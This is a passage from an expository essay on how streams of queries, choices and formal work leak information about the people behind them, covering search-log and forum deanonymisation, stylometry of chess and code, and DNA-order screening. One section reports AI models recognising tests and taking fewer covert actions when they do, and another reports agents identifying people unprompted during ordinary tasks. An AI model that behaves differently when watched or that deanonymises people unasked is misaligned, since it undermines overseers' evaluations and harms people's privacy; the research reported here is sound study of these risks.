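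An ordinary channel takes in the whole secret and then produces the whole output, which doesn't describe an exchange like this one. Alvim, Andrés and Palamidessi (2010), in *Information flow in interactive systems*, showed that the simple picture fails once secrets and observations alternate, and that channels with memory and feedback can replace it. They measure leakage by directed information, a quantity introduced by the information theorist James Massey:

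I(X₁…Xₙ → Y₁…Yₙ) = Σ I(X₁,…,Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁,…,Yᵢ₋₁)

Here Xᵢ is the secret at step i and Yᵢ is what the observer sees at that step. The only change from the chain rule is that each term leaves out the secrets of later steps, which cannot have influenced what the observer has already seen. Andrés's thesis, *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011), describes the result as roughly mutual information minus the dependence of the next input on the previous output. The result is zero in the example with two techniques.

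Alvim's thesis, *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), argues that the flow from observations back to secrets is a characteristic of the system and should not count as leakage. Leaving it out gives the right measure of how much an interface lets through, but not of how well an AI can predict its users, because an AI that steers people can predict them without being told anything. Anyone trying to keep an AI from forming a human model would need both measures.

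### Institutions change their goals

The 98% figure also assumes that the institute keeps one purpose throughout. In a poster, Mardziel and colleagues point out that models of information flow usually treat secrets as static, although passwords expire, diagnoses change and military convoys move. Their metric measures what an observer learns about both a secret and how it changes.

Suppose the institute tosses a coin after every ten problems to choose its next purpose, and the observer knows when the tosses happen. Evidence from before a toss doesn't help the observer guess the current purpose, so it guesses that purpose correctly at most 73% of the time, no matter how long it watches. But it learns more in total about the institute's past and present purposes, because each period's purpose is independent and the leakages add. Over 100 problems, the transcript leaks ten times 0.25, or about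 2.5 bits, compared with 0.92 bits for the institute that never changed its purpose.

A change in priorities gives no protection if an observer can predict it. If the institute alternates between batteries and submarines every ten problems, an observer that knows the schedule can swap the labels in every other period and pool all the evidence. Its guesses about past and future periods are then right 98% of the time again. Real institutions change less regularly than this but more predictably than a coin flip, since budgets run for a year and a new director tends to bring new priorities. Of everything an observer learns, the pattern of these changes may stay true the longest.

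### Two results on language models

Researchers have applied the same mathematics to language models with the roles reversed, so that the observer is an outsider who learns about the model or obtains information through it.

In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) estimated how many bits each reply from seven language models leaked about an outsider's target, such as whether the model would reveal instructions its developer had hidden, and counted the queries the outsider needed. An outsider who saw only the words of the answer needed about a thousand. Showing the probabilities that the model assigned to its words cut this to about a hundred, and showing its full written reasoning cut it to a few dozen. When each query built on earlier replies, doubling the leakage halved the number of queries needed. On a logarithmic plot of queries against leakage, the slopes for the seven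 models ran from −0.97 to −1.03, where −1 is exact inverse proportion. When the queries were prepared in advance, the slopes ran from −0.32 to 0.26, and the relationship no longer held.

Kaneko and Baldwin also claim that reaching an error of ε takes at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries when each query leaks I bits. The institute is a counterexample. With a leakage of 0.029 bits per problem, the formula requires about 190 problems for an error of 2.2%, but 100 are enough. A guess with a 2.2% chance of error needs only about 0.85 bits of the 1-bit secret. In principle 30 problems could supply that, so 30 is the highest minimum that can be proved from mutual information. The formula is still a good guide to how the number of problems grows, since each further halving of the error takes roughly the same number of additional problems.

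A year earlier, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, had asked how much forbidden knowledge a person could piece together from many individually harmless replies. Their measure counts only gains in confidence in the forbidden answer. They prove that if each reply leaks at most ε, and the limit applies to every reply without regard to the earlier ones, then k replies leak at most

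kε + a term for the dependence between interactions

The extra term corresponds to the dependence in the chain rule. It is zero if the model's replies are independent, or fully determined, given the hidden answer. Users of a domain-restricted AI can't assume a similar condition holds, because they usually read one answer before they write the next problem.

Glukhov and colleagues also propose a safeguard that randomly replaces replies with an empty one, just often enough to keep the leakage per reply below ε. The system's usefulness falls in the same proportion. To keep total leakage constant while the number of queries rises tenfold, the system must answer a tenth as often, so users receive no more real answers than before. Users of a domain-restricted AI would face a similar limit if they added up their own leakage and capped the total. At 0.029 bits a problem, an institute that wanted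 to reveal less than a tenth of a bit about its purpose could send at most three problems.

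## What search logs have revealed about the people who searched

The two-purpose institute and its proportions are made up. The best-documented long streams of real queries come from web search engines. Their logs record much of what a transcript does, including what somebody asked, in what order, when, and often which answer they chose.

### The AOL release and the studies that followed

In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches that some 650,000 users had made over three months. It had replaced each user's name with a number that stayed the same across all of that user's searches. *Privacy Preserving Web Query Log Publishing* (Milani Fard, 2012) reprints one line of the file, which records a search for HIV testing in a county in Florida at 14:04:56 on 30 March 2006 and a click on the third result.

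Soon afterwards, reporters from the New York Times traced searcher No. 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, from the content of her searches. Picking one person out of about 300 million Americans takes about 28 bits of information. The number linked all her searches, so the reporters could combine what they revealed, and no single search had to supply all 28 bits.

In *"I Know What You Did Last Summer"* (2007), Jones, Kumar, Pang and Tomkins studied how much a search history reveals about the searcher's traits. According to *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026), Jones and colleagues could infer age, gender and location with varying accuracy, which narrowed down who the searcher might be. Someone who knew a person's combination of interests could also use it to find that person's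 history in the log.

Knowing a searcher's gender gives about 1 bit of information about who they are, and knowing their age to within ten years gives about 3. Knowing which town they live in gives about 13, if the town has 30,000 people and the country has 300 million. If these traits are independent, an observer who knows all three has narrowed 300 million candidates to about 2,000. A few unusual interests may then be enough to identify the person.

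Replacing each word with a code would have only partly protected AOL's users. Another study from 2007 looked at logs coded this way, where the same word always gets the same code. Milani Fard explains the weakness with the query "HIV treatment". An observer with an older log in plain words knows roughly how often people search for those two words together, so they can look for two codes that appear together about as often. The transit problem with its human words deleted had the same weakness.

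Milani Fard also discusses shortening sessions and deleting rare queries. Shortening sessions breaks the link between each session and the rest of the user's history, but it doesn't hide what a single query reveals, and it makes the log less useful for research. Deleting rare queries removes many identifying ones but also a lot of harmless material, because so many queries in a large log occur only a few times.

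### Linking records with language models

Finding Thelma Arnold took skilled people some effort, and for years the need for that effort provided most of the protection for everyone else in such files. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), at Virginia Tech and the consultancy Accenture, tested whether an AI agent could do the work instead.

The researchers started with AOL search histories that each had more than 200 searches and contained clues to a location. A language model removed those in which users had identified themselves, for example by searching for their own name. From the rest, the researchers chose 40 in which the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests kept coming up. An agent built on Google's Gemini read each history, drew up a rough profile of the user and searched the web for people who fitted it. For 10 of the 40 histories,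 it found a specific person and the researchers could corroborate the match by hand.

One of the ten had searched repeatedly for a specialised professional field, some local institutions and a particular kind of venue. Many people would fit any one of these, but the agent found only one person in public records who fitted them all. In other cases the agent linked the history to a person through a business's web domain, a licence or the unusual title of a creative project. Identifying the person also reveals who made the history's searches about health, debt or family trouble.

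The rate of ten identifications in 40 is a poor guide to the average AOL user, because the researchers had picked promising histories, each more than six times as long as the average of about 31 searches. AOL's file contains no names to check against, so every identification depends on how well the searches match the public record.

Ko and colleagues could measure success properly on film ratings that Netflix had published for a competition, again without names. In 2008 Narayanan and Shmatikov had shown that a handful of known ratings could pick out a user. Ko and colleagues drew 1,000 users at random and gave an agent a few of one user's ratings and their dates, with about half of the ratings changed by one star and the dates moved by up to 21 days. The agent had to find that user's record among the 1,000.

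With only two films, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right user 79.2% of the time. The 2008 method scored 56.0% when it tolerated date errors of up to 14 days, and 60.2% when it tolerated errors of up to 21 days. The second version is the fairer comparison, because the researchers had introduced errors of up to 21 days. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 scored 53.3%, and its results varied widely between samples. With eight films, every method scored at least 97%.

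The secret here is which of 1,000 users the observer is looking for, or about 10 bits. Two noisy ratings raise the chance of a correct guess from 0.1% to 79.2%, so they leak at least 9.6 bits of min-entropy. The older method's 60.2% corresponds to 9.2 bits. Both methods had the same data, so the difference comes from how well each one used it.

The agents also made such links when nobody had asked them to. Ko and colleagues built a benchmark that paired anonymous records with records containing the matching names. Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases when its task was an ordinary piece of analysis. GPT-5 did so in 19 of 20 when the researchers explicitly asked for an identification. Telling the agents to respect privacy reduced the linking but also made them worse at their assigned task. A domain-restricted AI might therefore draw conclusions about its operators even if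 nobody asks it to.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied forum posts, in which people say more about themselves than they do in searches. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities were known because they had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and links. An agent with web access then tried to identify each user, at a cost of 1 to 4 dollars a profile. It named 226 of them (67%) correctly and gave 25 wrong names.

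For larger numbers of accounts, the team built a fixed sequence of steps. One model extracts identifying details from the posts, a similarity search shortlists candidates, and a model then reasons about the shortlist and rates its confidence. When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99% of accepted matches were right, the method linked 45.1% of the Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile. Without the reasoning step it linked 4.4%, and an adaptation of the 2008 Netflix method linked 0.1%. On the harder task of matching one person's activity across different film communities on Reddit, the full method linked only 2.8%.

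Lermen and colleagues concede that people who publicly link their accounts are probably easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous. They also tried their agent on partly redacted interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published. The agent appeared to identify 9 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The researchers had to judge those matches by hand and say they can't be sure of the exact number.

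### Google's search data under the Digital Markets Act

AOL changed almost nothing in its log except the names. Google has since altered its search data much more heavily to comply with the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that puts special duties on the largest online platforms. The law requires Google to anonymise the data and share it with rival search engines. Google originally kept a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed the identical text in the past 13 months. According to the trade publication PPC Land, this rule and a second threshold removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries, and only one company had bought a licence to the data.

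In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Alphabet to use a different method. The main steps below come from the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* and d'Entremont and colleagues.

| Part of the record | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| Identity | Remove account, device and network identifiers |
| Time | Keep the day of the search and delete the hour |
| Rare entities | Delete any query containing an entity, such as a full name or street address, unless more than 50 signed-in users searched for that entity in the past 13 months |
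| Length | Delete queries longer than 95% of those in the same language |
| Groups | Release a record only if at least 1,000 signed-in users shared its region, language and device type that day |
| Links between searches | Keep at most three related queries together, under a random identifier |

With day-only dates, the log no longer shows the hour of a search or when someone went to bed. It still shows roughly how long people interacted with the results, because Google must replace exact durations with ranges instead of deleting them. The entity threshold removes rare names but leaves rare combinations of common words. The last rule breaks up long search histories like the one used to identify Thelma Arnold, since a fragment usually contains one search and perhaps a rewording or two. Companies that receive the data must also keep it separate from their other data, must not try to identify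 anyone, and must submit to audits.

In October and November 2026 d'Entremont and colleagues tested these rules with a motivated intruder test, in which a competent team tries to identify people using public information. They had six months of data from six countries. They mostly started from named people, chiefly speakers at conferences and other events. The event programmes showed where each person had been and when, and the team then looked for searches from that region and week that fitted the person's biography.

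Suppose a speaker of a minority language travels from a small town to a conference in another region. If a fragment written in that language, from the conference region and that week, is about library opening hours in the small town, it may have only one plausible author. Gemini did most of this matching, and in the later stages the team forwarded its suggestions without reviewing them.

The team targeted 98,501 people and proposed a match for 1,972 of them. Google checked the matches against its account records and confirmed that 93 contained at least one fragment from the right person, which is 0.094% of the people targeted. Each confirmed match took about 3 hours of work, or roughly 105 euros in wages, excluding Google's time and the cost of running Gemini. D'Entremont and colleagues don't think such a sum would deter anyone.

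Before the test, they had set a threshold of 0.47%, below which they would regard the risk as insignificant. They began with a 5% risk, the strictest limit they found in standards for sharing sensitive data with selected recipients. They lowered it to about 1% to allow for errors in the data and because, in past studies, only 23% of suspected matches could be verified. They assumed a 30% chance that somebody would deliberately attack the data and a 12.6% chance of a breach. If V is the share of people whom an attack can identify, the risk is approximately

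0.30V + 0.126V = 0.426V

Keeping this below 1% requires V to be below 2.35%. They divided that among five teams that might attack independently, leaving 0.47% for each.

The result, 0.094%, is about a fifth of the threshold, but the margin depends on how uncertain cases are counted. Google could neither confirm nor reject 761 of the proposed matches, for example because the searcher hadn't signed in. If all of them were correct, the rate would be 0.867%, well above the threshold. That is very unlikely, since only 5.7% of the matches Google could assess were right. Even at 0.094%, an attack on a million similar targets would correctly identify about 940 people.

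An attacker would also struggle to use the results. For every correct match, the team made 12 that Google rejected, and an attacker without Google's records couldn't tell which were correct. A successful match typically contained only one correct fragment, so it revealed little of the person's wider search history.

Alphabet paid for the study, supplied the data and judged the matches. According to d'Entremont and colleagues, it didn't design the test or choose the attacks. The low rate contradicts what Alphabet had been saying in public, so pressure from the sponsor doesn't obviously explain it. The study's other main conclusion, that the Commission's rules have gaps, suits Alphabet better.

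Google scientist Sergei Vassilvitskii told Reuters that in Alphabet's own test earlier in the year, an internal team of hackers had identified users in less than two hours (Carrier Management, 2026). *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable*, a legal commentary from Wolters Kluwer, urged caution because Alphabet hadn't published the findings. According to the Commission's later decision, as summarised by d'Entremont and colleagues, between 10 and 15 engineers and outside experts had worked for at least two months on one week of Irish data, and Alphabet reported that they had identified several people in under two hours.

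The Commission replied that the test was neither representative nor realistic, but changed several rules in response. Alphabet had tested the April 2026 draft, which required groups of only 50 users. The July decision raised the minimum to 1,000 and capped the fragments at three queries. The two results are compatible because Alphabet showed that attackers could identify some people under the draft, while d'Entremont and colleagues measured how often their own attack worked under the final rules.

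The Commission also used a language model to try to reassemble users' histories from the fragments. In groups of 1,000 queries, accuracy was as low as 10% for moderately similar queries and close to random guessing for dissimilar ones. The Commission, too, has an interest in the outcome, because it was testing rules it had written.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What the observer had | Whom the researchers chose | Result |
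|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues, AOL | More than 200 linked searches per person | 40 promising histories | 10 people corroborated |
| Lermen and colleagues, Hacker News | A summary of each person's posts | 338 people who had linked their accounts | 226 people identified |
| d'Entremont and colleagues, Google | Fragments of at most three searches | 98,501 people with public profiles | 93 people identified |

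The largest difference is probably how much material can be linked to one source. In the institute example, an observer who sees three problems guesses the purpose correctly 65% of the time, and one who sees a hundred is right 98% of the time. An observer who has a hundred problems from many institutes, and can't tell which belong together, stays near 65%. Anyone who read the AOL file could use its numbers to group each person's searches, whereas Google's random identifiers expire after three queries.

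The researchers also selected people differently. Ko and colleagues chose histories because they were rich in clues. The people in the Google test had detailed public biographies, which should have made them easier to find than most, but nobody had checked whether their searches contained anything distinctive. When the team that ran the Google test worked from promising fragments towards a name, as Ko and colleagues had done, it investigated 24 and found two suspects, both with the lowest possible confidence.

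The attackers in the Google test were weaker in some ways than real ones might be. Ethical rules prevented them from targeting anyone they knew, and they couldn't paste whole queries into outside search tools. They also had no search logs or advertising data of their own, which a rival search engine would have. But they were free to attempt what the contracts forbid.

None of these studies attacked the same users' searches both with and without the protections, so it isn't possible to say how much the fragments contributed compared with the entity threshold or the choice of targets.

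### From a person's name to an institute's purpose

Google's fragments are hard to trace partly because there are so many of them. The shared data contains a median of 1.86 billion records a day, from 30 countries. An AI that serves a single institute receives far fewer problems and can assume that they all come from the same users. Splitting those problems into groups of three would therefore hide nothing if the AI could remember the earlier groups.

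People also search in ordinary language, and the attacks on search logs and forum posts depended on matching towns, employers and hobbies to public records. Formal problems contain much less of this information. But a rule like the entity threshold would be hard to apply to them, because a research team may be the only people who have ever written down a particular lemma. If the rule deleted every problem that 50 other users hadn't also posed, it would remove nearly everything the team wanted to ask.

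Searches are usually more ambiguous than an institute's problems. An institute that asks for the strongest hull of a given weight is probably interested in hulls, but d'Entremont and colleagues point out that somebody who looks up an illness may have it, may be worried about a child or a colleague, or may just have read about it.

Identifying a person also takes more information than learning a purpose. It took about 28 bits to single out Thelma Arnold, but it takes only 1 bit to learn the institute's purpose, and an observer can do so without identifying anyone. If 1,000 engineers in one region search on the same day for steel that can withstand deep water, each is hidden in a group of 1,000, but anyone who reads the log can see what the group is working on. The Commission's rule sets only a minimum group size. Milani Fard describes a stricter standard, ℓ-diversity, which requires every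 group to contain several different values of the sensitive fact.

The Commission's tests didn't directly address what an outsider could infer about people without finding their records, and d'Entremont and colleagues counted only names. European guidance describes testing for such inferences by preparing the data twice, with and without a person's searches, and comparing what an outsider can infer from each version. D'Entremont and colleagues couldn't do this because they didn't have Google's original logs. An institute would have its own original records, so it could make the comparison by giving one copy of an AI its real problems and another copy the same problems with one project removed.

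## What chess moves, code and scientific problems reveal about their authors

The attacks on search logs relied on words such as the names of towns and illnesses. A domain-restricted AI would see formal statements instead, which might leak much less. Chess games and computer programs are a good way to test this, because they contain little or no natural language and there are large archives in which the player or programmer is known.

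### Chess players

*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether chess players can be identified from their moves alone. The researchers gave a system 100 labelled games by each of 2,844 players on the website Lichess, then had it identify which of those players had played another set of 100 games. Many players memorise their openings, so the researchers used only the moves from about the 15th onwards. The system picked the right player 86% of the time, and 98% of the time when the openings were included.

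The system is a neural network that turns each game into a list of 512 numbers. The researchers trained it to produce similar lists for games by the same player and dissimilar lists for games by different players. The average of a player's lists represents that player's style, and the system names the candidate whose average is closest to the unnamed player's. It worked equally well for players whose games were not used in training. Accuracy was 92.6% among players with similar ratings, so the system was not just detecting how strong a player was.

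*Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) reports 94.4% with 47,864 candidates, apparently using whole games. The last column of the table gives the min-entropy leakage each result implies if every candidate is equally likely at the start.

| Study | Candidates | Correct | Leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| McIlroy-Young and colleagues, without openings | 2,844 | 86% | 11.3 |
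| The same, larger group | 41,184 | 54% | 14.4 |
| The same, top players | 2,157 | 31% | 9.4 |
| Omi and colleagues | 47,864 | 94.4% | 15.5 |

The 54% result reveals more than the 86% result, because finding one player among 41,184 takes more information than finding one among 2,844. Even the 31% result for top players amounts to a leak of over 9 bits. The 31% may understate how recognisable strong players are, because the network had trained only on amateurs' games.

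The number of games matters a great deal. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) describes an earlier method that identified 98.3% of 400 players from 100 whole games. With ten games, and only the moves after each side's 15th, it identified 11%. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) treats a player's style as a probability distribution over games, which is the same thing as a row in a channel's table. An observer estimates that row by averaging numerical features over N games. The chance that its error exceeds the expected error by more than t is at most

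exp(−N t² / 2R²)

where R is the largest size that one game's features can have. Halving t therefore takes four times as many games for the same guarantee.

The 2020 study also tested using only blunders, defined as moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10%. Accuracy rose slightly, from 98.3% to 98.9%, although blunders made up only about 35% of the moves. This is a problem for the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted. If inspectors' mistakes are as personal as chess players', the evidence that best identifies an inspector also shows what that inspector tends to miss.

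### Programmers

Programmers have even more freedom than chess players, since there are endless ways to write a program that does a given job. *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015) used entries to Google Code Jam, a contest in which everyone solves the same problems, so differences between entries come mostly from the programmers. Given eight labelled programs by each of 1,600 programmers, the classifier attributed a further program to the right person about 94% of the time.

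Much of the information was in the programs' structure. A compiler represents a program as a syntax tree, which records, for example, that a loop contains a condition and the condition contains a comparison. In a test with 62 programmers, features of this tree alone identified the programmer with 96% accuracy. Reformatting the code or deleting the comments would not change the tree. Attribution was easier when the tasks were harder and the programmers more skilled, which is worrying for an interface meant to pass on hard problems from experts.

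Compilation translates a program into instructions for a processor and discards many of the author's choices, including most names. *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2015) still identified who wrote a compiled program 96% of the time among 100 candidates and 83% of the time among 600. With only one labelled program per candidate, accuracy among 100 was 65%. Aggressive compiler optimisation lowered accuracy from 96% to 89%, and deliberate obfuscation lowered it only to 88%. For real projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, accuracy was lower, at 65% among 50 programmers, partly because people reuse each other's code.

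These classifiers needed training for each set of candidates. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) reports that language models with no special training, given one reference program per author, identified who wrote a program with up to 65% accuracy for C++ and 68.7% for Java.

Rewriting everything in a neutral style isn't guaranteed to hide who wrote a program. Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2022) proved in *I still know it's you!* that no algorithm can reliably rewrite any given program so that nobody can tell which of k authors wrote it. They propose a weaker standard that measures how uncertain an attacker remains about the author. The proof doesn't rule out a neutral style for a formal problem language, because such a language could be much more restrictive than C++.

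### Formal proofs

Mathlib is probably the public archive closest to what a domain-restricted theorem prover would see. It is the main library of mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to identify people from their Lean proofs, and Mathlib would be a hard place to try it first. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) describes automatic checkers that enforce shared conventions and a review that every contribution has to pass. Both make personal habits less likely to remain in the published proofs.

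Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, studied which theorems people single out, for instance by naming them or listing them as a file's main results. A simple model ranked theorems using features such as the length of the statement and the length of the chain of earlier results behind the proof. Given one theorem that people had singled out and one that they hadn't, the model ranked the first higher 78% to 83% of the time, depending on how people had singled it out.

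Mathematicians shared most of this taste. A single set of feature weights kept between 91% and 99% of the model's advantage over chance across three ways of singling out theorems. In ordinary mathematics papers, individual authors also had small but stable preferences of their own. Someone's choice of theorems may therefore reveal more about mathematicians in general than about that person, and leakage about mathematicians in general is harder to measure.

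Gangloff also asked a language model to write dull variants of well-known theorems and tested whether the features could identify the original. Features based only on the theorem and its proof identified it 33% of the time, compared with 21% by chance. Adding how predictable the statement was from the preceding text in its file raised this to 62%, compared with 26% by chance in a slightly different test. Gangloff treats the improvement as a flaw in the test, because people write the earlier part of a file with the main theorem in mind. An AI that receives problems in order has the same advantage. Mathlib files also contain English documentation, so purely formal context might reveal less.

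An AI can also learn about people from how they file theorems. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Network Structure of Mathlib* that human classifications differ from the logical structure, and that about half of the coupling between results runs across the library's named categories. If a problem keeps its library name, the AI therefore learns something about people that it couldn't work out from the logic.

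### Research plans as trade secrets

For an institution, the more valuable secret is usually what it is working on. A laboratory that needs a gene often orders it from a company that makes DNA. The order is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and anyone can look up in a public database which protein it encodes. Forty orders for the same gene with a few letters changed each time suggest that the laboratory is trying to modify that protein. Similarly, a drug company's request to find molecules that bind to one protein may show which disease it hopes to treat.

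SecureDNA checks DNA orders for dangerous sequences, such as parts of pandemic viruses, without reading the orders. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe how it works:

1. The DNA maker's computer cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, some of them only 30 letters long.
2. It converts each piece into a code, or hash, that can't be reversed directly. This isn't enough on its own, because someone could hash every likely piece and look for matches.
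3. A separate key server therefore mixes a secret key into each hash. The DNA maker first disguises the hash with a random number, so the key server never learns what it is processing.
4. A database holds the dangerous sequences, hashed with the same key, and reports any matches.

In the standard version of the third step, the DNA maker sends h^β, where h is the hash and β is the random number. The key server raises this to its secret power k and returns h^(βk). The DNA maker then removes β to get h^k. To prevent one hacked server from exposing everything, SecureDNA splits the key among several servers, for example so that any three out of five can do the calculation.

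The database still gets some information about an order: its length, which dangerous sequences it matches, and possibly whether parts of it also occur in other customers' orders. Baum and colleagues tested the system on anonymised orders totalling 67 million letters, and over 99% of the sequences passed. Even without names, they noticed that many of the rejected genes appeared to come from a single customer ordering numerous variants.

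SecureDNA can work on disguised orders because it only needs to check whether two pieces are identical. An AI asked to improve a protein has to work with the protein's structure. Cryptography can do more than compare hashes, and *Encrypted machine learning of molecular quantum properties* (2022) describes a way to make predictions without the user or the database owner revealing private data. But that protects the user from the database owner. A capable AI running under encryption would still be processing the real problem, and its conclusions about the user could affect its answers.

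Numerical answers can also reveal more than they appear to. Chemists often describe a molecule by a fingerprint, a list of n bits that record which substructures it contains. According to *Private Collection Matching Protocols* (2022), someone who learns how similar a secret molecule is to n + 1 known molecules can reconstruct its whole fingerprint. The reason is easy to see for one common measure of similarity, the Tanimoto coefficient:

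s = c / (a + b − c)

Here a and b are the numbers of 1s in the secret and known fingerprints, and c is the number they share. Rearranging gives c − a·s/(1+s) = b·s/(1+s). Since c is a sum of some of the secret bits, each comparison is a linear equation in the n secret bits and a. Enough suitably chosen comparisons determine all n + 1 unknowns.

*MosaicLeaks* (2026) tests a similar risk for AI agents that do research for a company. An observer sees only the agent's web searches and has to combine them to infer private facts. The searches are in ordinary language, but they leak partly because later searches depend on what the agent has found in private documents. In a sequence of lemmas, later ones would similarly depend on what had already been found.

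### Tests and real use

The best-studied inference AI models make about the institution behind a task is whether it is testing them. Like the institute's purpose, this is one bit of secret information. Developers test models before release, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier work in which leading models distinguished records of tests from records of real use better than chance, though the best model did worse than a simple human baseline. A model's activations can contain this information even if the model never mentions it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six models. For every model, the classifier ranked a random test prompt above a random real one more than 70% of the time. If its scores follow two bell curves of equal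 width, 70% is equivalent to guessing correctly about 64% of the time, which is roughly what the observer of the two-purpose institute achieves after three problems.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that models mentioned being tested more often after training meant to reduce covert behaviour. The models may have become better at spotting tests, or more inclined to write down their suspicions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the model mentioned being tested about as often in safety tests as in real use, except in one test of resistance to jailbreaks, but warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

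Models can recognise a mathematical test because they have seen it before. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, among the benchmarks that models recall. Format is another clue, but *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, found that the signals persisted when the researchers rewrote the prompts.

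Recognising a test can change an AI's behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* summarises work in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and removing that reasoning could increase such actions. Kumar and Garrabrant's builders run their transit AI on made-up cities before giving it the real one. If nobody ever revises a made-up city or asks a follow-up question about it, the AI could learn to tell made-up cities from the real one without knowing anything about testing.

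### Piecing together a hidden fact

An AI can also learn a fact that no single problem contains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to predict distances between known cities and five places identified only by labels such as "City 50337". They used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise to the distances. Each example revealed little, but distances to a few cities are enough to locate a point on the globe. After training on about 5,000 examples per place, the model could often identify the city, its country and what people ate there, none of which was stated in the examples.

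In other versions of the experiment, a model that saw individual coin flips during training could state whether the coin was biased, and a model that saw pairs of inputs and outputs could write down the function that connected them and compute its inverse. The models were unreliable, especially on complicated structures, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 did worse than it had after training when the researchers instead put up to 200 examples in one prompt and didn't let it write out its reasoning, and it failed completely on the cities and coins. Newer models that reason at length might do much better within a session, so this is weak evidence that a designer needs to worry only about retraining.

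### What the observers already knew

Most of these observers had help that a domain-restricted AI might not get. The systems that identified chess players and programmers had labelled samples of each candidate's work. GPT-3.5 could name Paris only because it had already learned world geography, and the models that recognised tests had been trained on text about tests. Without such help, an AI might discover that a stream of problems has two sources with different habits but be unable to tell that the sources are people, or which people they are.

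Recognising style depended much less on knowledge of humans. The chess network worked from board positions and moves, and its training required only information about which games had the same player. Names mattered only at the end. A domain-restricted AI could get equivalent information without extra labelling if each session came from one team and the system later trained on the sessions. It could then learn to recognise a team by its habits, and might use them to predict which constraint the team would forget or which kind of proof it would keep. Even if the AI had no concept of a person, this would be a human model because it would let the AI predict what people do.

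## What accepting or rejecting an answer tells the AI

When an institute chooses between several answers to one problem, its choice is evidence about what it wants. Suppose an AI returns 16 designs each working day and its users keep one. The choice has 16 possible outcomes, so by the counting bound it reveals at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Over 250 working days, the limit is 1,000 bits. If the users instead accept or reject each design separately, there are 2¹⁶ possible sets of verdicts, so the limit is 16 bits a day, or 4,000 bits a year.

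### Why the actual leakage is lower

An AI would normally learn much less than this about its users' goals. If X is the goal and Y is the choice, their mutual information is H(Y) − H(Y|X). This is small if the AI could already predict the choice, or if the choice has little to do with the goal.

If the users always keep the shortest proof and the AI knows this, it learns nothing new from seeing which one they kept. Suppose instead that the AI gives one of 16 answers a 70% chance of being kept and splits the other 30% evenly among the rest. The entropy of the choice is then 2.05 bits, compared with 4 bits if all 16 were equally likely. Some of that information will reflect accidents, such as which file somebody opened first.

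Many verdicts come from software. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof whoever sent it, and the AI could run the same checker itself, so it learns little about people from the result. People reveal more when they accept or reject answers that the software has already approved. If they accept nine in ten of these answers, each verdict has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and 16 verdicts reveal at most 7.5 bits.

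A verdict can leak information only if it reaches the AI through its context, memory or training, so the counting bound applies only to the feedback the AI receives. If the AI is told only whether any of the 16 designs was usable, the limit is 1 bit a day, even if the users ranked all 16 in private.

### How a choice becomes evidence about goals

Robotics researchers have worked out how to draw conclusions from such choices, because they want robots to learn what people prefer. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat almost everything a person does around a robot as a choice from a set of options C. The person is more likely to choose an option c if it scores higher on their reward function r, which gives a number to each outcome:

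P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), summed over every option c′ in C

The number β measures how reliably the person picks what they want. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high β they nearly always choose the best option.

Suppose a battery institute wants either lightness or low cost, and the AI gives each goal a 50% probability. It offers one light design and one cheap design. The design that suits the institute's goal has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0. With β = 1, the institute keeps the design that suits its goal with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%. If it keeps the light one, Bayes' rule gives

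P(lightness | light design kept) = (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 73%

The choice has leaked 0.16 bits. Two more choices in favour of lightness would raise the probability to 95%. With a more careful institute (β = 3), the first choice alone would raise it to 95% and leak 0.72 bits.

For a person who always picks the best option, the formula reduces to a set of inequalities. When that person keeps one design out of 16, the AI learns that r is at least as high for that design as for each of the other 15, and each inequality rules out some of the reward functions the AI was considering. Together, the 15 inequalities carry at most 4 bits, because the choice had only 16 possible outcomes.

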